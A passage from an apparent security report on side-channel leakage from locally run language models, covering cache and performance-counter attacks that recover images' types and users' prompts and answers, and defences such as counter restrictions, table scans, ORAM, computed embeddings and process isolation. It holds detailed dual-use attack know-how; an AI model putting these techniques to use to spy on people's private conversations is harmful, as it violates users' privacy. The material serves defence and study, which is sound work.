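The test conditions also favoured the observer. Hadad and Guri set `perf_event_paranoid` to −1 while collecting data and pinned the programs to chosen cores. They say the same events are available at level 2, which is true for a program running under the same account, but they do not report the attack's accuracy at that level. Their script also launched the model, which gave it the start time of each picture. An outside program would have to find a running server and detect where each request begins and ends.

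### Whether attention explains the difference

Hadad and Guri's explanation is that a vision encoder finds few features in noise, so its attention layers use less memory, while a structured picture gives them more to process. This explanation conflicts with how attention normally works.

The encoder in LLaVA v1.6 divides each tile of 336 by 336 pixels into small squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 of them. For each pair of squares, an attention layer computes a weight $w_{ij}$ that expresses how much square $i$ should draw on square $j$. It then forms

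$$o_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the list of numbers that represents square $j$. In a blank or noisy picture, many of the weights may be close to zero. The program still reads $v_j$ and multiplies it, because checking each weight and skipping the small ones would usually take longer than doing the arithmetic. There are 576² = 331,776 weights per tile for each attention head in each layer, whatever the picture shows. The other layers multiply matrices whose sizes are equally fixed. A dense model of this kind should make the same memory accesses for an X-ray as for a grey rectangle.

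Some software skips work depending on the values it processes, and the experiment does not rule out that llama.cpp did so somewhere. But something outside the encoder could also have changed the counts.

The gap of 1 billion cache misses is far too large to come from opening the image file, even though noise hardly compresses and a page of text compresses well. An uncompressed picture of 672 by 672 pixels occupies about 1.35 MB, or 21,000 cache lines. Reading it a hundred times would cause about 2 million misses.

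The length of the answer is a better candidate, since a model might well generate a shorter answer about static than about a chest X-ray. During decoding, the program reads nearly all the model's weights for each new token. If the model had 7 billion parameters in about 4 GB, which is typical for this compression format, generating each token would mean reading about 64 million cache lines. Sixteen extra tokens could then account for a gap of 1 billion misses, or somewhat more if the processor's prefetching kept some reads out of the count.

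The timings limit this explanation but don't rule it out. Prompt evaluation left only about five seconds for everything else, enough for a short answer on one core. If the times in the table cover only prompt evaluation and the miss counts cover the whole process, a difference in answer length would change the miss counts but hardly affect the times. That would fit the results for noise and documents, which differ by 0.7 billion misses but only 0.2 seconds. If both columns cover the whole run, 0.2 seconds is too short to generate eleven extra tokens, and the difference in misses must have another cause.

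A small experiment would largely settle this. It would fix every answer at one token, shuffle the order of the images and count misses again. If the gap disappeared, the counters would have been measuring the answer, and padding its length would help. If the gap remained, the encoder would be the next component to examine. A user who only wants to block the leak can restrict the counters without waiting for the result, because the restriction works in either case.

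### Graphics processors, power sensors and process statistics

`perf_event_paranoid` does not cover counters that a graphics driver provides through its own interface. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and colleagues used GPU counters to infer properties of a neural network that another program was running. NVIDIA responded with a security advisory in 2019 (CVE-2018-6260), and its drivers have since let only administrators read these counters by default. A developer can restore general access with a driver option on Linux or a control panel checkbox on Windows, and as with `perf_event_paranoid`, access tends to stay open afterwards. Intel's graphics driver for Linux has a comparable setting, `perf_stream_paranoid`, which by default reserves machine-wide measurements for privileged programs. These restrictions matter a good deal for a mixture-of-experts model on a GPU, since the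 main GPU attack by Ding and colleagues depended on such counters.

These controls do not block cruder readings. On a typical Linux machine, any user can run NVIDIA's monitoring tool, `nvidia-smi`, to see how busy the GPU is, how much memory it is using and how much power it draws. These readings are enough to show when a request started and finished.

Intel processors estimate their energy use and update the figure about a thousand times a second, and Linux used to let every user read it. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp et al., 2020) showed that these readings could reveal cryptographic keys. Linux then restricted the energy file to administrators, and Intel issued a microcode update that can make the readings less precise. AMD also published an advisory about the Linux driver that exposed its energy counters. The energy figures are also available through perf_events, but only as machine-wide measurements,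 so setting perf_event_paranoid to level 1 or higher blocks ordinary programs from reading them there.

A much slower sensor can pick up leakage from a language model than from a cipher. Recovering a key requires detecting tiny differences between operations, whereas the bursts of work that distinguish a picture split into three tiles from one split into five last many seconds. Small boards need particular attention for this reason. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, for example, have sensors on their supply lines, and Linux generally publishes such readings as files that any user can open. An administrator can restrict access to those files to a monitoring service, but battery and fan software that relies on them may then stop working.

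Restricting a measurement tool does not necessarily restrict access to the sensor behind it. On a Mac, Apple's power tool, `powermetrics`, requires administrator rights, but third-party monitors such as macmon obtain power figures on M-series chips without them.

Process statistics are the hardest of these measurements to withhold, because ordinary software depends on them. Linux provides a directory of statistics for each running program under `/proc`. The `hidepid` option hides the directories of other users' programs, but not those of programs under the same account, and Hadad and Guri assume the attacker runs under the same account. The option also leaves `/proc/stat` readable. This file reports total processor time for the whole machine, and Hadad and Guri say it is enough to measure how long a picture takes to process. Android blocks apps from reading both other apps' directories and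 `/proc/stat`. A desktop could do something similar by running untrusted programs in a container with a filtered view of `/proc`, though this would break system monitors inside the container.

### What developers lose and how to restore it

People who only use a local model will not notice these restrictions, but developers may lose the tool they use to find out why a model is slow. A profiler from Linaro, a company that makes software for Arm processors, needs level 2 or lower to collect hardware counts, according to Linaro's *Permissions*. One Debian user, commenting on the news site LWN, spent some time working out why his profiling code had stopped working, then wrote a script to lower the level at every boot. A configuration from a Spanish supercomputing centre, BSC's *Set perf paranoid to 0 by default*, lowers the level for a whole machine.

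Such permanent fixes create the conditions the attack needs. Once a start-up script has lowered the level, every program on the machine gains the extra access, including an editor plug-in installed months later. Lowering the level with a command is better because the change lasts only until the next reboot, but many workstations run for weeks between reboots.

The Linux kernel documentation describes two ways to give access to specific users instead of a whole machine. The administrator can create a group (perf_users in the example), let only its members run the perf tool, and attach CAP_PERFMON to that tool. Or the administrator can set up a shell that has the privilege and let group members open it through sudo, the usual Linux command for running programs with extra rights. The shell is better suited to temporary access, since the privilege ends when the developer closes it and sudo records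 who opened it and when. But programs started from the shell inherit the privilege, which makes it unsafe for running untrusted code.

The documentation's example also gives the perf tool a second privilege, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process inspect other programs' memory. Kernels from 5.9 onwards don't require this privilege for counting, so it is safer to leave it out on a machine that handles private data.

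For some years, a fault in both Ubuntu and Debian undermined this arrangement. Their strictest levels recognised only the old, broad CAP_SYS_ADMIN. In Pellizzer's test on Ubuntu at level 4, a program with CAP_PERFMON could not open counters for processor cycles, instructions or cache references until he applied his patch. Bader (2025), in *CAP_PERFMON insufficient to get perf data*, announced in November 2025 that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had applied the fix to releases including 22.04 and 24.04. Stephan (2021), in *CAP_PERFMON should override kernel.perf_event_paranoid=3*, reported the same fault in Debian and proposed the same one-line change. Debian's 2025 notice under the same title closed the report as part of bug-tracker maintenance, which is not evidence that anyone fixed the fault, so a Debian administrator should try CAP_PERFMON on the installed kernel before granting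 anything broader.

Micay (2016) explains in *security,perf* that a developer can switch Android's restriction off and on from a computer connected through the system's debugging tool. An ordinary app has no such connection, so it can't lift the restriction this way.

However a developer temporarily opens access to performance measurements, they can avoid exposing private data by profiling with public pictures and invented prompts, then restoring the restriction before real work resumes. Substitute data is usually enough because performance problems rarely depend on the content of a particular picture or prompt.

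### Adding noise to the measurements

If developers need the counters all the time, Hadad and Guri suggest that the operating system could instead add noise to the counts by making idle cores read memory or disturb the cache while the model processes an image. This uses power and slows other programs, and their own load test gives little reason to expect it to work well. In that test, they kept two additional cores busy with a program that stresses the processor and its last-level cache, and counted cache misses again.

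| Condition | Noise image | X-ray | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machine | 16.9 billion | 17.9 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Two more cores under load | 17.1 billion | 18.1 billion | 1.0 billion |

The load raised both averages by 0.2 billion, and an observer can cancel a constant shift by recalibrating. To hide the gap between the averages, the load's effect would have to vary between requests by a comparable amount. The table shows only averages, so the load may have widened the spread of individual counts and made single pictures harder to classify. The shift is probably small because perf_events, when counting for one program, leaves out other programs' misses, so a background task can affect the model's total only by evicting its data. Noise inside the model's own process would add to the total directly, but adding 2 billion misses means moving about 128 GB through memory for one picture.

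Even well-designed noise weakens with repetition. Suppose each count is the true average for its type of image plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The mean of $n$ counts has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, because high and low errors partly cancel. If two types differ by Δ and the observer puts a threshold halfway between them, the chance of a wrong answer is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

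where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the measured gap of 1 billion and hypothetical noise of 2 billion, twice as large as the gap, the error falls as follows.

| Pictures of the same type observed | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 64 | 2% |

Doubling the noise only forces the observer to collect four times as many counts, and each doubling requires more memory traffic from the defender. Noise therefore gives some protection to a person who submits one private picture and never another like it, but little to a clinic that processes sixty X-rays in a morning. Making the noise a fixed function of the picture would stop an observer from averaging it out over repeats of that picture, but the observer could still recover the average over sixty different X-rays.

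Intel's blurring of energy readings adds almost no overhead because the processor only alters the reported number, but in principle an attacker could also defeat it by averaging many samples. Refusing access to the readings prevents this because the attacker has no samples to average.

### Measurements that need no permission

Blocking access to every counter and sensor does not stop a co-located process from timing a small task of its own and detecting when the model slows that task down. Restricting counters therefore does not hide the tile count, and the padding from the previous section is still necessary if an image's shape is sensitive.

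Cache contention also remains measurable at every level of `perf_event_paranoid`, because a program can time evictions without the kernel's permission. Browser makers responded to similar attacks by giving web pages a less precise clock, but that would not work for ordinary programs, because they can make their own clock by running a second thread that continually increments a variable.

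## Hiding which token is looked up

No permission setting stops a program from timing its own memory, so the software that runs the model has to make sure those timings don't depend on the text. The token tables need attention first, because the token itself determines which address the software reads. If a table starts at address $A$ and each entry takes up $E$ bytes, the entry for token number $t$ starts at

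$$A + tE.$$

$A$ and $E$ normally stay the same while the process runs, so looking up the token for "cancer" reads the same address in every conversation. An observer who has learned to recognise reads of that address can detect the word weeks later.

### How the two tables differ

The embedding table is large and comes from the model file, whose layout is public. In the small Meta model, each embedding is 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 4,096 bytes, and fills 64 cache lines. Many inference engines map the file into memory instead of copying it, so any other program that maps the same file shares that memory. If that program reads a token's row, a fast read reveals that the model has just used that token.

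Evictions from the L1 cache would tell it much less. A row of 64 consecutive lines touches each of the 64 sets once, whichever token it belongs to. (Compressed rows are shorter and may touch only some of the sets.)

The detokenization table is small, and the program builds it in its own private memory. llama.cpp uses a plain array. Hugging Face's tokenizer library uses a hash table, whose layout differs from one process to the next but stays fixed once the process has started. Other programs can't share this table, but a short text record touches only one or two L1 sets. For pages of 4,096 bytes and cache lines of 64, Weiss and colleagues give the set as

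$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{tE \bmod 4096}{64} \right\rfloor.$$

With 32-byte records, the pattern repeats every 128 tokens.

Detokenization runs on the CPU, but sources disagree about where the embedding lookup runs. The best evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who tried their attack on ten inference frameworks with a GPU installed and default settings. It worked on nine, including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and failed on Hugging Face Transformers, which did the lookup on the GPU. The test used only 20 texts per framework and dates from around January 2025, so newer versions may behave differently. Until someone checks the installed version, it is safer to assume the lookup runs on the CPU.

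### What researchers recovered from embeddings

Gao and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers from llama.cpp on an Intel desktop processor, in work presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Their program needed read access to the model file but never sent the model a prompt. Across five models, the average character-level similarity to the original text was 94.8% for recovered answers and 82.7% for recovered prompts.

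They also report a success rate, based on a score for how close a reconstruction is in meaning to the original. To set the threshold for a privacy breach, they asked 100 people whether reconstructions captured the private content of the original sentences. A majority agreed once the score exceeded 0.77, so they counted any reconstruction above that score as a success. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of answers and 99.9% of prompts.

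The figure for prompts should be read with caution because the scrambled order of a longer prompt is harder to restore. For prompts of about 200 tokens, character-level similarity fell to between 32% and 35%, although almost all still counted as successes. In a separate test, the researchers withheld the cache measurements and reconstructed the prompt from the answer alone. The success rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.8%, because answers tend to repeat the question. A defender who hides the embedding lookups but leaves the answer exposed elsewhere therefore protects the exact wording of a prompt but not its subject.

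In *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025), the observer watched only a few hundred tokens at a time, because checking more took so long that the cache had often discarded the evidence. A single observation recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English answers. The researchers chose to watch the most frequent English tokens, so much of that 40% would be words such as "the" and "and", which reveal little about the topic.

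An API key, a random password that one program uses to log in to another, was easier to recover. It contains no common words, but its characters come from a small set, so fewer tokens cover most of it. Adiletta and Sunar recovered an average of 80–90% of a key from one exchange. Recovering the whole key took 18 exchanges when they watched 200 tokens and nine when they watched 400.

Their model ran on an NVIDIA GPU, and they were not certain why a program on the CPU could detect its lookups. They suspected unified memory, an NVIDIA feature that keeps the CPU's and GPU's copies of data consistent. A simpler explanation is that they used llama.cpp, which Gao and colleagues found to expose its lookups on the CPU even with a GPU present. If so, turning off unified memory would not help.

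### What researchers recovered from detokenization

Weiss and colleagues had a weaker signal. A classifier correctly identified the token from a single cache measurement less than 1% of the time. They instead grouped tokens that produced similar measurements and trained a language model to turn a sequence of group labels into readable text.

They used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check whether the reconstruction meant the same as the original. This check was sometimes too lenient, as when it passed a sentence in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi". Their success rates can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues, who used a similarity threshold.

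| Setting (first 32 tokens of the answer, llama.cpp) | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 11th-generation Intel | 61.55% | 44.52% |
| Newer 13th-generation Intel | 38.40% | 31.97% |
| Live OpenClaw agent | 30.12% | not reported |

The desktop figures come from a controlled setting, in which the researchers recorded the table lookups separately and matched the recordings to existing chat texts. The timing was therefore cleaner than in a real conversation. The success rate fell by half when they tested the attack live on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that manages files and other personal tasks. Tokens were harder to identify with Llama-3 than with Phi-3-mini, probably because Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large and more tokens share each cache set.

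Whole answers scored higher than their opening segments, reaching 87.42% for Phi-3-mini on the desktop, because a grader can recognise the gist of a long text even when many words are wrong. The gist may be what someone asking about an illness wants to keep private.

The three studies depend on different conditions, and a defender can use these to work out which of them apply to a given machine.

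| | Gao and colleagues | Adiletta and Sunar | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table observed | Embeddings | Embeddings | Detokenization |
| Text recovered | Prompt and answer | Answer | Answer |
| Memory shared with the model | Model file | Model file | Program code only |
| Lookup must be visible to the CPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it is by default |
| SMT | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
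| Practice prompts to the victim's server | None | None | 250 or more |

Ending memory sharing would stop the two embedding attacks, and disabling SMT would stop the L1 measurements that the detokenization attack relies on. But the lookup would still depend on the token, so a different kind of observer might exploit it unless the lookup is changed to remove that dependence.

### Reading the whole table

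The simplest way to hide which entry a program wants is to read all of them. The program goes through the table from the first row to the last and gives each row $i$ a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if $i = t$ and 0 otherwise. It then forms

$$e = \sum_i m_i\, W[i].$$

An ordinary lookup skips this multiplication. The program accesses every address in the same order for every token, so neither quick reads nor evictions reveal which token it looked up. An observer can still count the lookups and see when they happen.

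The code must not use an ordinary "if" to pick the row, because the processor would then run different instructions for the matching row. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses masked vector instructions to blend every row into the result. Compilers sometimes turn such code into a branch, so a developer should check the compiled program as well as the source.

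A rough estimate shows how much the table's size matters. It assumes the small Meta model's 128,256-token vocabulary, 32-byte text records and 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The model has about 1.24 billion parameters, or 2.5 GB at 16 bits each, so that bandwidth allows about 20 tokens a second, or 50 ms per token.

| Estimate, per token | Embedding table | Text table |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one entry | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
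| Data read | 525 MB | 4.1 MB |
| Time at 50 GB/s | 10.5 ms | 0.08 ms |
| Added to 50 ms | 21% | 0.2% |

Measurements suggest that the estimate is optimistic. Umar and colleagues scanned the embedding table of GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter language model from 2019, on a server processor. The table holds 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers, about 206 MB, and each scan during decoding added 19.9 ms, a speed of only about 10 GB/s. At that speed, scanning the Meta model's embeddings would take about 51 ms and halve its generation speed. Scanning the text table would take 0.4 ms, which is still less than 1%.

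For detokenization, a full scan seems to need very little extra computation to fix a leak that exists in nearly every local set-up. However, common C++ libraries store short strings inside their records and longer ones elsewhere in memory, so a scan of the records alone would still end with a token-dependent read. The developer has to give every token a fixed-size slot and handle the few very long ones separately, for example by splitting them over several slots. The program also has to copy the same number of bytes every time, because the work of copying varies with length.

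The server's formatting code then processes the text, and the computer draws each letter on the screen by fetching its shape from a font. Both steps also depend on the text. A scan removes the lookup that researchers have exploited, but the code for these later steps wasn't written to keep the text secret.

### The cost of a long prompt

These figures are for a single embedding, but prefill needs one for every token in the prompt. By the estimate above, a separate scan for each token would take 2.7 seconds in total for a 256-token prompt and 21 seconds for a 2,000-token letter.

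Batching cuts memory traffic back to 525 MB for the whole prompt, because the program can read each row once and compare it with all the prompt's tokens before moving on. It doesn't reduce the masked copying in the same way, because every row must still be processed for every token. The copying takes about 263 million multiplications per prompt token, compared with roughly a billion in the model's layers, so prefill would need about a quarter more arithmetic. A GPU handles this work well, and a CPU less so.

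Umar and colleagues scanned the table separately for each prompt token, but this added only 1.4 ms per token, compared with 19.9 ms in decoding. This is probably because 16 threads worked on different tokens at once and reused rows already in the cache.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) avoids reading the whole table by moving a row every time the program reads it. One version, Path ORAM, stores the rows in a tree whose nodes each hold a few rows, some of them dummies. A list called the position map assigns each token to a leaf, and the token's row is either on the path from the root to that leaf or in a small holding area called the stash.

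To fetch a token's row, the program reads the entire path and picks out that row. It then assigns the token to a new random leaf and writes the path back, placing each row as far down as its assigned leaf allows. An observer sees a random path each time, and two lookups of the same token produce unrelated paths.

For 128,256 rows, the tree would have about 17 levels. With four rows per node, a path contains roughly 70 rows, or 280 KB, compared with 525 MB for the full table. But the position map is itself a table indexed by token, so an ordinary lookup in it would leak the token again. The program has to scan the whole map or keep it in a smaller ORAM, and it also has to search the stash without revealing which row it takes.

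This bookkeeping explains why a variant called Circuit ORAM is much faster in software, even though it reads two more paths per lookup. Its stash needs only 10 rows, whereas Path ORAM's needed 150 in the tests by Umar and colleagues.

### Computing embeddings instead of fetching them

A program can also avoid the table altogether by calculating the embedding from the token number. Umar and colleagues adapted a method called Deep Hash Embedding, which earlier researchers had designed to save memory in recommendation systems. It first puts the token number $t$ through many simple hash functions,

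$$y_j = \big((a_j t + b_j) \bmod p_j\big) \bmod m,$$

where $a_j$, $b_j$, $p_j$ and $m$ are fixed integers. GPT-2 medium used 2,048 of these functions. The program scales the results to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them through a small neural network, in this case with four layers, which outputs the embedding. It reads the same weights in the same order for every token.

The researchers timed all the methods on GPT-2 medium with a 256-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The model ran inside an Intel SGX enclave, a hardware-protected area of memory, on a server processor with 16 threads. The last column is the prompt time plus 128 times the time per answer token.

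| Method | Prompt | Each answer token | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 184 ms | 37.2 ms | 4.9 s |
| Full scan | 535 ms | 57.1 ms | 7.8 s (+59%) |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 ms | 51.5 ms | 9.9 s (+101%) |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms | 5.2 s (+5%) |
| Computed embeddings | 190 ms | 38.9 ms | 5.2 s (+5%) |

Umar and colleagues favour computed embeddings, and their figures support this for a server that handles many requests at once. ORAM has to process tokens one after another because each read rearranges the tree, while the neural network can process a whole batch together. With twelve simultaneous requests, decoding was 7% faster with computed embeddings than with Circuit ORAM. A person using a laptop usually sends one request at a time, and there the two methods take practically the same total time.

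Circuit ORAM also works with an existing model and doesn't change its answers. Computed embeddings require further training, and the researchers had to adjust the entire model, not just the new part. Afterwards its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 15.0, compared with 14.6 for the version with a table. That is a small increase, but perplexity doesn't show whether the model has become worse at a particular job, such as copying drug names. These results are also for GPT-2 medium, and the method may work better or worse in a newer, larger model.

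Computing embeddings takes less memory than looking them up through ORAM. The extra network added 56 MB, or 4% of the model's size, while the ORAM tree took up 514 MB and added 38%. For someone who downloads a finished model, ORAM's extra memory is probably easier to accept than retraining the model to use computed embeddings. A developer who trains a model for a private device could build in computed embeddings from the start.

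None of these timings cover detokenization, because Umar and colleagues assumed that a trusted device would handle the text. A neural network would be a poor way to produce the text anyway, because words, unlike embeddings, have to be exact. ORAM would work, but the table is only 4 MB, so a full scan is simpler and easier to check.

### Keeping the embedding table on the accelerator

A separate graphics card has its own memory and caches, so moving the embedding lookup there hides it from a program that watches the CPU's caches. This is why the attack by Gao and colleagues failed on Hugging Face Transformers. The move takes up at most 525 MB of the card's memory for the small Meta model. It may need no extra memory if the card already holds the embedding table, since many models use the same numbers to score the next token.

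A setting that places all the model's layers on the GPU may leave the embedding table on the CPU. Nine frameworks leaked even with a GPU present, so a user can't assume from a busy GPU that the lookup happens there. Moving the table to the GPU achieves little on chips such as Apple's M series, where the CPU and GPU share a cache.

The lookup still depends on the token when it runs on the GPU, and other programs on the same GPU may share its caches. Gao and colleagues suggest that existing GPU cache attacks could be extended to embeddings, although those attacks would have to distinguish many rows that compete for the same cache set. Detokenization stays on the CPU, so moving the lookup to the GPU protects the prompt better than the answer.

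### Decoys, reshuffling and restarts

Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading additional, randomly chosen rows along with the real one. They did not test this, and an observer could probably use a language model to pick out the real token. With 15 decoys per token, the observer sees 16 candidates. GPT-2 medium's perplexity of 14.6 means that context alone narrows its 50,257 tokens to the equivalent of about 15 equally likely ones. The chance that any of the 15 random decoys falls among those is below 1%, so the real token is usually the only candidate that fits. Decoys taken from the model's own list of likely next tokens would be harder to rule out, but the candidates would still reveal the topic.

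Reshuffling the table makes an observer's earlier measurements useless. The program moves the entry for token $t$ to a new position $\pi(t)$, where $\pi$ is a random permutation. But each lookup then has to find $\pi(t)$, and reading it from a list indexed by token leaks the token just as the original table did. The program can avoid this by scanning the whole list or by computing $\pi$ with a secret key.

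Even then, every lookup of a token reads the same location until the next reshuffle. As with a substitution cipher, an observer can guess that the most frequently read locations probably hold common words. An observer who can send prompts to the server can also learn the new layout directly. In a test on a laptop, Weiss and colleagues needed 250 specially designed prompts and about six minutes to reach a success rate above 55%, compared with 57.51% for a complete set of measurements. Reshuffling once an hour would therefore leave the observer about 54 minutes to use the learned layout. Reshuffling before every answer would be far more effective, since the observer's own prompts would no longer share a layout with the victim's answer, but repeated words within the answer would still read the same locations. ORAM prevents this by moving each row after every read.

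There is little reason to reshuffle the text table. A reshuffle reads and writes every record, so it takes at least as much memory traffic as two full scans, and a full scan hides the token completely.

Restarting the server has a similar effect to reshuffling if the new process arranges its memory differently. Weiss and colleagues report that measurements from one process do not carry over to another. There is some reason to doubt this, because in their formula the cache set depends only on an entry's position within a 4,096-byte page, and Linux's address randomisation moves memory by whole pages. For a plain array like the one in llama.cpp, a restart might leave much of the pattern unchanged. Anyone relying on restarts should compare measurements from before and after one.

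Frequent restarts make a patient observer's work harder. An observer who avoids attention by sending only ordinary-looking questions needs about 7,650 of them and roughly three hours to learn the layout, so hourly restarts would interrupt every attempt. The user has to wait for the model to reload each time. Restarts don't stop the attack by Gao and colleagues, which gets the layout from the model file and needs no practice prompts. An observer can also store measurements and decode them later, so restarting after a sensitive conversation doesn't protect it if the observer has already learned the layout.

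### Before and after the lookup

All these measures start from a token number, but the user types text. The tokenizer searches a dictionary for pieces of that text and decides which ones to join, and both the addresses it reads and the number of steps it takes depend on the words. A full scan of the embedding table doesn't hide either of these. Umar and colleagues leave tokenization out of their design because they assume a cloud service, where the user's own device turns text into tokens before sending them. With a local model, the hostile program runs on the device they trust.

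Hiding the tokenizer's work is harder than hiding a token lookup. A program could compare every position in the prompt with every dictionary entry, but a prompt the length of a long letter would require billions of comparisons, and the rules for joining pieces would have to be checked exhaustively too. A simpler partial measure is to tokenize the prompt on another trusted machine, or in a process that shares no core or library with untrusted programs.

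The step that chooses the next token also needs checking. Umar and colleagues rewrote the search for the highest score so that it runs the same instructions whichever token wins, adding less than 0.4% to generation time. Some local programs also lower the scores of recently used tokens to discourage repetition, and the obvious way to do this is to go straight to those tokens' places in the list of scores. The list has one entry per token, so it becomes another table where lookups can reveal tokens, and the program repeats these lookups at every step.

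## Separating the model from other software

Developers can rewrite every step that handles text so that its memory accesses never depend on the words, but most people who install a finished product can't. They can still keep untrusted programs away from the files, memory and processor cores that the model uses. Most of the measures below leave the model's answers unchanged, and several don't slow it down.

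### Whether malware needs a side channel

A malicious program running under the user's own account seems to have little use for side channels. It can copy a photograph of a hospital letter from the Pictures folder, whereas timing the model would reveal only that the photograph was tall. It may also find the conversation on disk. Ollama, for example, saves prompts typed into its terminal client as plain text in the home folder unless the user turns this off.

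Hadad and Guri reply that modern operating systems isolate each program's memory, so a malicious program can't read the model's memory or intercept the picture on its way to the model. They also assume that the program can't capture the screen. They are mostly right about memory, but the objection is about files, which memory isolation does not protect. Their attacker also runs under the victim's own account, which usually has wide access to files, so how well their reply holds depends on the system.

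| Where the hostile program runs | What it can usually read without asking the user | Is a side channel the easier route? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, conventional program | Most of the user's files, and the screen | Rarely |
| Linux, conventional program | The user's files, and on older X11 desktops also the screen and keystrokes | Rarely |
| macOS, conventional program | Much of the home folder, but not Desktop, Documents, Downloads or the screen | Sometimes |
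| Linux, strict Flatpak sandbox | Its own files | Often |
| Android or iOS | Its own files | Often |

(Flatpak is a packaging system for Linux applications. Its sandbox is only as strict as the permissions each application requests, and many request the whole home folder.)

Phones are the clearest example of a system on which malware may need a side channel. Android gives every app its own user account, so one app can't open another's photographs, and measuring shared hardware may be the only way to learn about them. But an Android app can't share an account with the model and read system-wide processor statistics, as the attacker Hadad and Guri describe does. It would have to time its own work instead. Hadad and Guri ran their experiments on Ubuntu, as did Weiss and colleagues, so the evidence is strongest for a system on which malware often has the easier option of opening files directly.

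Even on a conventional desktop, some text never reaches a file that malware can open. A chat program may keep temporary conversations only in memory, or the model may belong to another user of the same workstation. Reading files can also trigger a permission prompt or leave an entry in a security log, while timing a cache normally does neither. Still, a desktop user worried about malware should protect the files first, because closing a side channel achieves little if malware can read the same text from a file.

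### A separate account and a sandbox

The easiest way to separate the model from other software is to run it under its own user account, which doesn't slow the server. Ollama's standard Linux installer already sets this up. Programs in the user's account then can't read the server's memory or, at the usual settings, its performance counters. The owner can also deny them access to the model file.

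However, the photograph, the chat window and the saved history usually stay in the user's main account. To protect them as well, the user has to keep the whole conversation in the second account, including the front end and the documents. This adds some inconvenience, such as switching sessions and moving files through a shared folder. It may be easier to give the untrusted programs their own account instead, since a person often has only a few programs they distrust and many that handle private files.

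A sandbox around the model server restricts what the server can do. On Linux, the service manager can hide home folders from it and block its internet access. This limits the damage if a malicious document tricks an AI agent into looking for passwords, but it doesn't stop another program from observing the server. A sandbox around the untrusted program is more useful against observation, because it can hide the list of running processes, deny access to the counters and confine the program to certain processor cores.

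Neither barrier changes how long the model runs or which cache sets it fills. A program in a different account can still measure both.

### Requiring a key for the local service

A separate user account does not stop other programs from sending prompts to the model. Weiss and colleagues note that Ollama listens on a fixed local port by default and answers any program on the machine. Access to the port does not depend on the user account, so a game can send requests just as the owner's chat program can.

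An observer can use this access to learn the server's cache patterns, since the 250 special prompts or 7,650 ordinary ones described in the previous section all went to the victim's own server. The access also helps with the earlier step of identifying the server's tokenizer library. The observer can request text while watching the code of several common libraries to see which one becomes active at the right moments.

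Requiring a secret key closes this route to programs that don't have the key. llama.cpp's server can require one, while Ollama's local interface needs a small program in front of it to check the key. llama.cpp can also listen on a Unix socket, a connection point that Linux protects with ordinary file permissions. Both checks take negligible time. A key gives no protection if it is stored in a settings file that every program under the user's account can read, so this measure works best with a separate account.

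Some observers don't need to steal a key. A malicious editor plug-in that legitimately uses the model already has one. An agent that reads incoming email will process text written by outsiders, which may give an observer some known words to match with measurements. A limit on requests helps against the plug-in. At 30 requests an hour, which few people exceed by hand, sending 250 special prompts would take more than eight hours, and sending 7,650 ordinary ones would take more than ten days. But an agent can exceed 30 requests an hour in normal use, so it would need a separate limit.

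Authentication does not protect against Gao and colleagues' attack on the embedding table, because that attack sends no prompts. It would also help less against the detokenization attack if cache patterns carry over from one process to another, as they might with llama.cpp, because an observer could then learn the patterns from a second copy of the same server.

### Ending memory-page sharing

Shared memory pages of the model file expose the embedding lookups, and shared pages of the tokenizer library's code reveal when the program is about to convert a token to text.

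The usual way to stop sharing the model file is to load it into private memory, which llama.cpp offers as an option. For a single server, this needs roughly as much memory as mapping the file. When memory runs short, the system can discard mapped pages and read them again later, but it has to write private pages to disk first. Private loading also uses more memory when several programs load the same model, because each keeps its own copy. The 3-billion-parameter model in InventiveHQ's *More CPU Threads Made My LLM Slower* has a file of about 2 GB, so two private copies take about 4 GB. lu_zero (2026) ran a 35-billion-parameter model with a file of 18.32 GiB, and two private copies would not fit in a computer with 32 GB.

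File permissions give almost the same protection without a private copy. If only the account that runs the model can read the file, no other account can map it. A hostile program can download the same model, but its copy is a separate file with its own pages in memory. Those pages stay separate unless the system searches memory for identical pages and merges them. Linux has a feature that does this, mainly for hosts that run many virtual machines, and it should stay off on a machine that handles private text.

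A private copy of the tokenizer library takes far less memory, usually megabytes. If the library takes 10 MB, a second copy adds 0.5% to the memory for the 2 GB model and about 0.05% for lu_zero's. The administrator can put the copy where only the model's account can read it and have the server load it. Other programs continue to use the public copy.

This small change removes a signal that Weiss and colleagues relied on. In a test with 1.2 million simulated conversions, watching the shared code detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms. On their desktop, the useful measurement began 8 microseconds after the signal and lasted 15 microseconds. If a model generates 20 tokens a second, that is 0.03% of the time between tokens. Without the signal, an observer would need another way to find that moment.

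A less accurate signal might still be enough for an attack. When Weiss and colleagues corrupted 15% of the symbols in their recorded sequences by deleting, inserting or swapping them, the success rate fell from 57.5% to about 30%. Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues write in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* that disabling memory sharing in general increases memory use, reduces speed and doesn't stop attacks that work by eviction.

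### Keeping other programs off the same core

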